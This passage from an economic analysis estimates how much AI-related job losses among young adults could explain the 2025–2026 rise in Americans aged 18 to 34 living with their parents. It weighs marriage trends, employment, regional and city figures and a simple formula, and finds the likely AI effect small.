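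McFall reports that Americans' median age at first marriage rose between 1976 and 2026 from 23.8 to 30.5 for men and from 21.3 to 28.6 for women. About 90 percent of people aged 25 to 34 who live with their parents have never married, up from 79 percent in 2000.

But high rents may delay marriage as well as moving out, since couples often do both at about the same time. If expensive housing leads couples to postpone their weddings and stay with their parents, a model that compares only people with the same marital status would attribute many of these cases to marital status and understate the role of housing. Acolin and colleagues try to account for this by treating marriage and having children as decisions that other conditions can influence.

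Sze followed people as they moved into or out of their parents' home and found that these moves had little connection with changes in their finances and a much stronger one with marriage and having children. People's own explanations also suggest that money is only one reason. When Pew asked adults in multigenerational households why they lived that way, 40 percent named financial issues as a major reason, according to Gioino.

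The marriage figures so far show no sign that AI is increasing co-residence by making young people wait longer to marry. Men's median age at first marriage was 30.2 in 2024, 30.8 in 2025 and 30.5 in 2026, while women's was 28.6, 28.4 and 28.6. Later marriage therefore can't explain the jump in co-residence in 2026.

### Most people who live at home have jobs

About 70 percent of 25- to 34-year-olds who live with their parents are employed, according to REI INK. The share of people in their late twenties who have a job and live with their parents rose from roughly one in nine in 2000 to nearly one in seven in 2025. Jones, of Realtor.com, calls this "a supply story, not an employment story". Realtor.com makes its money from the housing market, so it has an interest in calls for more homes.

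The employment figures support part of her argument. Of the 7.5 million people aged 25 to 34 living with their parents, about 5.3 million have jobs. If the other 2.2 million all found work and moved out, the share of this age group living with their parents would fall from about 16 to 12 percent.

Young adults can have jobs and still be unable to afford to move out. Fewer than one in five of those living with their parents earn enough to comfortably afford local rents, according to Apartment List's *More young adults now live with their parents* (2024). A graduate who wanted an office job but works 20 hours a week in a shop counts as employed. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 25 percent of people under 30 said they weren't working or were working only part-time because they couldn't find adequate work, according to Gigafact (2026). AI could therefore keep people living with their parents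 by pushing them into worse jobs, and the share of young adults with jobs wouldn't show it.

Research on young people who lose work suggests a link between employment and living with parents. According to BAM's *1 in 3 Young Adults Still Live with Their Parents*, Joanne Hsu of the University of Michigan found that young people were staying at home or returning partly because they found it harder to cope with financial shocks. Debt can make such shocks worse. For example, defaulting on a student loan damages a borrower's credit record, which landlords may check.

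Moving home can also make it harder to find work. *Geographic Mobility and Parental Co-residence Among Young Adults* (2024) used the ACS and a survey that follows the same families over time to study people aged 18 to 35. Those who moved back in with their parents seemed to pay little attention to the local job market and were more likely to end up in places with high unemployment. Moving home may therefore explain part of the link between joblessness and living with parents.

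### Signs of an AI effect since 2022

If AI were keeping young people at home, the share living with their parents should have risen most among those whose jobs AI affects most. The available figures allow only rough tests of this.

The employment gap in payroll records is largest at ages 22 to 25, with little or no gap after 30. But between 2025 and 2026, the share living with parents rose by about two percentage points both at ages 18 to 24 and at ages 25 to 34. The proportional increase was far larger for the older group, which started at 16 percent, compared with 58 percent for the younger group.

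The comparison isn't precise, because the younger group includes many teenagers and full-time students. In Realtor.com's data, co-residence has fallen a little among people aged 28 and 29, but not among those aged 25 and 26. Realtor.com says this is because the older ones found homes while interest rates were low, whereas the younger ones wanted to move out just as rents and rates surged. Weak entry-level hiring could also have kept those aged 25 and 26 at home, but most people who were that age in 2025 reached the usual age for finishing college before ChatGPT appeared.

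Young women are more likely than young men to work in the jobs most exposed to AI. The share of women aged 25 to 34 living with their parents reached a record 13.6 percent in 2025, while the share of men had peaked at 22 percent in 2020, according to Gigafact. This fits an AI effect, but the gap between the sexes had been narrowing for decades. At ages 18 to 24, 57.1 percent of men and 47.1 percent of women lived with their parents in 2000, according to the Census Bureau's *Young Adults Living At Home* (2004). Realtor.com's counts imply shares of roughly 59 and 56 percent in 2025. Nearly all of the increase at these ages was among women, and later marriage and more time in college could explain much of it.

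About a third of people aged 25 to 29 who live with their parents have a four-year degree, up from less than a quarter in 2000. That share would have risen even if graduates and non-graduates had each remained as likely to live with their parents as before, because more young people now have degrees. A useful test would compare how the shares of graduates and non-graduates living with their parents have changed since 2022.

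**Region.** The next table shows the payroll gap between the most and least AI-exposed jobs, from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, alongside the latest change in co-residence with parents, from Carbonaro.

| Region | Employment gap, ages 22 to 25, November 2022 to June 2026 | Change in share of 18- to 34-year-olds living with parents, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| West | −26 points | +0.6 point |
| Northeast | −26 points | −2.3 points |
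| South | −16 points | +1.4 points |
| Midwest | −14 points | +1.4 points |

Living with parents increased most among young adults in the two regions where young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell behind least. If AI were causing the increase, we would expect the opposite pattern. But the two sets of figures cover different periods and age groups, and four regions are too few to prove anything.

The figures for cities look more consistent with an AI effect. Between 2020–22 and 2023–25, the share of young adults living with their parents rose by 4.3 percentage points in San Francisco and 3.9 points in San Jose, two centers of the technology industry. These were the second- and third-largest increases among the cities Carbonaro lists, between Las Vegas at 4.4 points and San Antonio at 3.8.

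Las Vegas is not known as a technology center, but its home prices have risen by 62.7 percent since 2019. The Bay Area figures could also reflect the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring, or an unusual starting point, since many people could work remotely and live elsewhere in 2020–22. AI might also raise co-residence there without taking anyone's job, if well-paid AI workers push up rents.

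### How much lost jobs could add

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much co-residence could rise because AI reduces employment:

*rise in co-residence = fall in the employment rate due to AI × (share of jobless people living with parents − share of employed people living with parents)*

If AI lowered young adults' employment rate by 2 percentage points, and those without jobs were 20 points more likely than those with jobs to live with their parents, the share of young adults living with their parents would rise by 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 percentage points. Most of those who lost work wouldn't move, because they already lived with their parents or would find another way to pay the rent.

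Realtor.com's figures make it possible to estimate the second number, with a further assumption about what share of each age group has a job. For example, about 22.1 million people were aged 25 to 29 in 2025. If 80 percent had jobs, 17.7 million were employed, and 3.2 million of them (18 percent) lived with their parents. Of the 4.4 million without jobs, 1.3 million (30 percent) lived with their parents.

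| Age | Assumed employment rate | Employed people living with parents | Jobless people living with parents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 60% | 50% | 69% | 19 points |
| 25 to 29 | 80% | 18% | 30% | 11 points |
| 30 to 34 | 80% | 11% | 20% | 9 points |

"Jobless" here means everyone without a job, including students and full-time parents. The differences depend on the assumed employment rates. At ages 25 to 29, an employment rate of 78 percent would give a difference of about 8 points, and 82 percent would give about 15.

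The payroll records give some possible values for AI's effect on employment. If every young worker missing from exposed jobs had found no other work, the group aged 22 to 25 would have lost 12 of every 110 jobs. That is the upper limit from the ADP sample and almost certainly far too high for the country. If half of the displaced workers had taken less exposed jobs, the group would have lost only 3.6 of every 101.6 jobs. The loss falls by more than half because each person who switches lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in less exposed ones, so fewer displaced workers are needed to produce the same gap between the two. The table assumes that, without AI, three-quarters of people aged 22 to 25 would have jobs, and it uses the 19-point difference for ages 18 to 24.

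| Case | Fall in employment rate | Difference in co-residence | Rise in co-residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2 points | 20 points | 0.4 point |
| Ages 22 to 25, half of displaced workers take less exposed jobs | 2.7 points | 19 points | 0.5 point |
| Ages 22 to 25, upper limit | 8.2 points | 19 points | 1.6 points |
| Ages 25 to 29, generous estimate | 3 points | 11 points | 0.3 point |

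The last row rests on three assumptions: the larger of the two payroll gaps for ages 26 to 30 (7.4 points) consists entirely of jobs lost to AI, half of the jobs at these ages are exposed, and nobody who lost a job to AI found other work.

Even the upper limit, a 1.6-point rise among people aged 22 to 25, is small compared with the changes it would need to explain. This group makes up about a quarter of people aged 18 to 34, so the rise would add only about 0.4 point to the 33 percent of 18- to 34-year-olds who live with their parents. At ages 30 to 34, where the share living with parents has risen by 5.6 points since 2000, the payroll records give no clear reason to expect any AI effect.

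At ages 25 to 34, jobless people are about 10 points more likely than employed people to live with their parents. By the same formula, the employment rate would have had to fall by 20 points in a year for lost jobs to raise co-residence by two points in 2026. If the true increase was only one point, employment would still have had to fall by 10 points. Unemployment at these ages was only 4.5 percent in October 2026, so lost jobs can't have caused most of the increase, whether or not AI was responsible for them.

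The formula could overstate the effect because jobless people differ from employed people in other ways. Someone with poor health may find it hard both to work and to live alone, so getting a job might not lead them to move out. Someone whose parents can support them may also take longer to look for work. In both cases, losing a job would raise the chance of living with parents by less than the difference between the two groups suggests. If many young people stayed at home, rents might also fall a little and let others move out.

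Using the 19-point difference could understate the effect for new graduates. The jobless group includes full-time parents supported by their spouses, and few of them live with their own parents. A single 23-year-old without a job has fewer alternatives to living with parents. If the true difference for such people were 40 points, the middle estimate for ages 22 to 25 would rise from 0.5 to 1.1 points, and the upper limit to 3.3 points.

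The formula also leaves out people who still have jobs. Some may earn less than they would have without AI, and others may stay with their parents because they fear losing their jobs. If that fear kept 1 in 100 employed people aged 22 to 25 from moving out, the share of everyone that age living with parents would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, more than the middle estimate of the rise from lost jobs.
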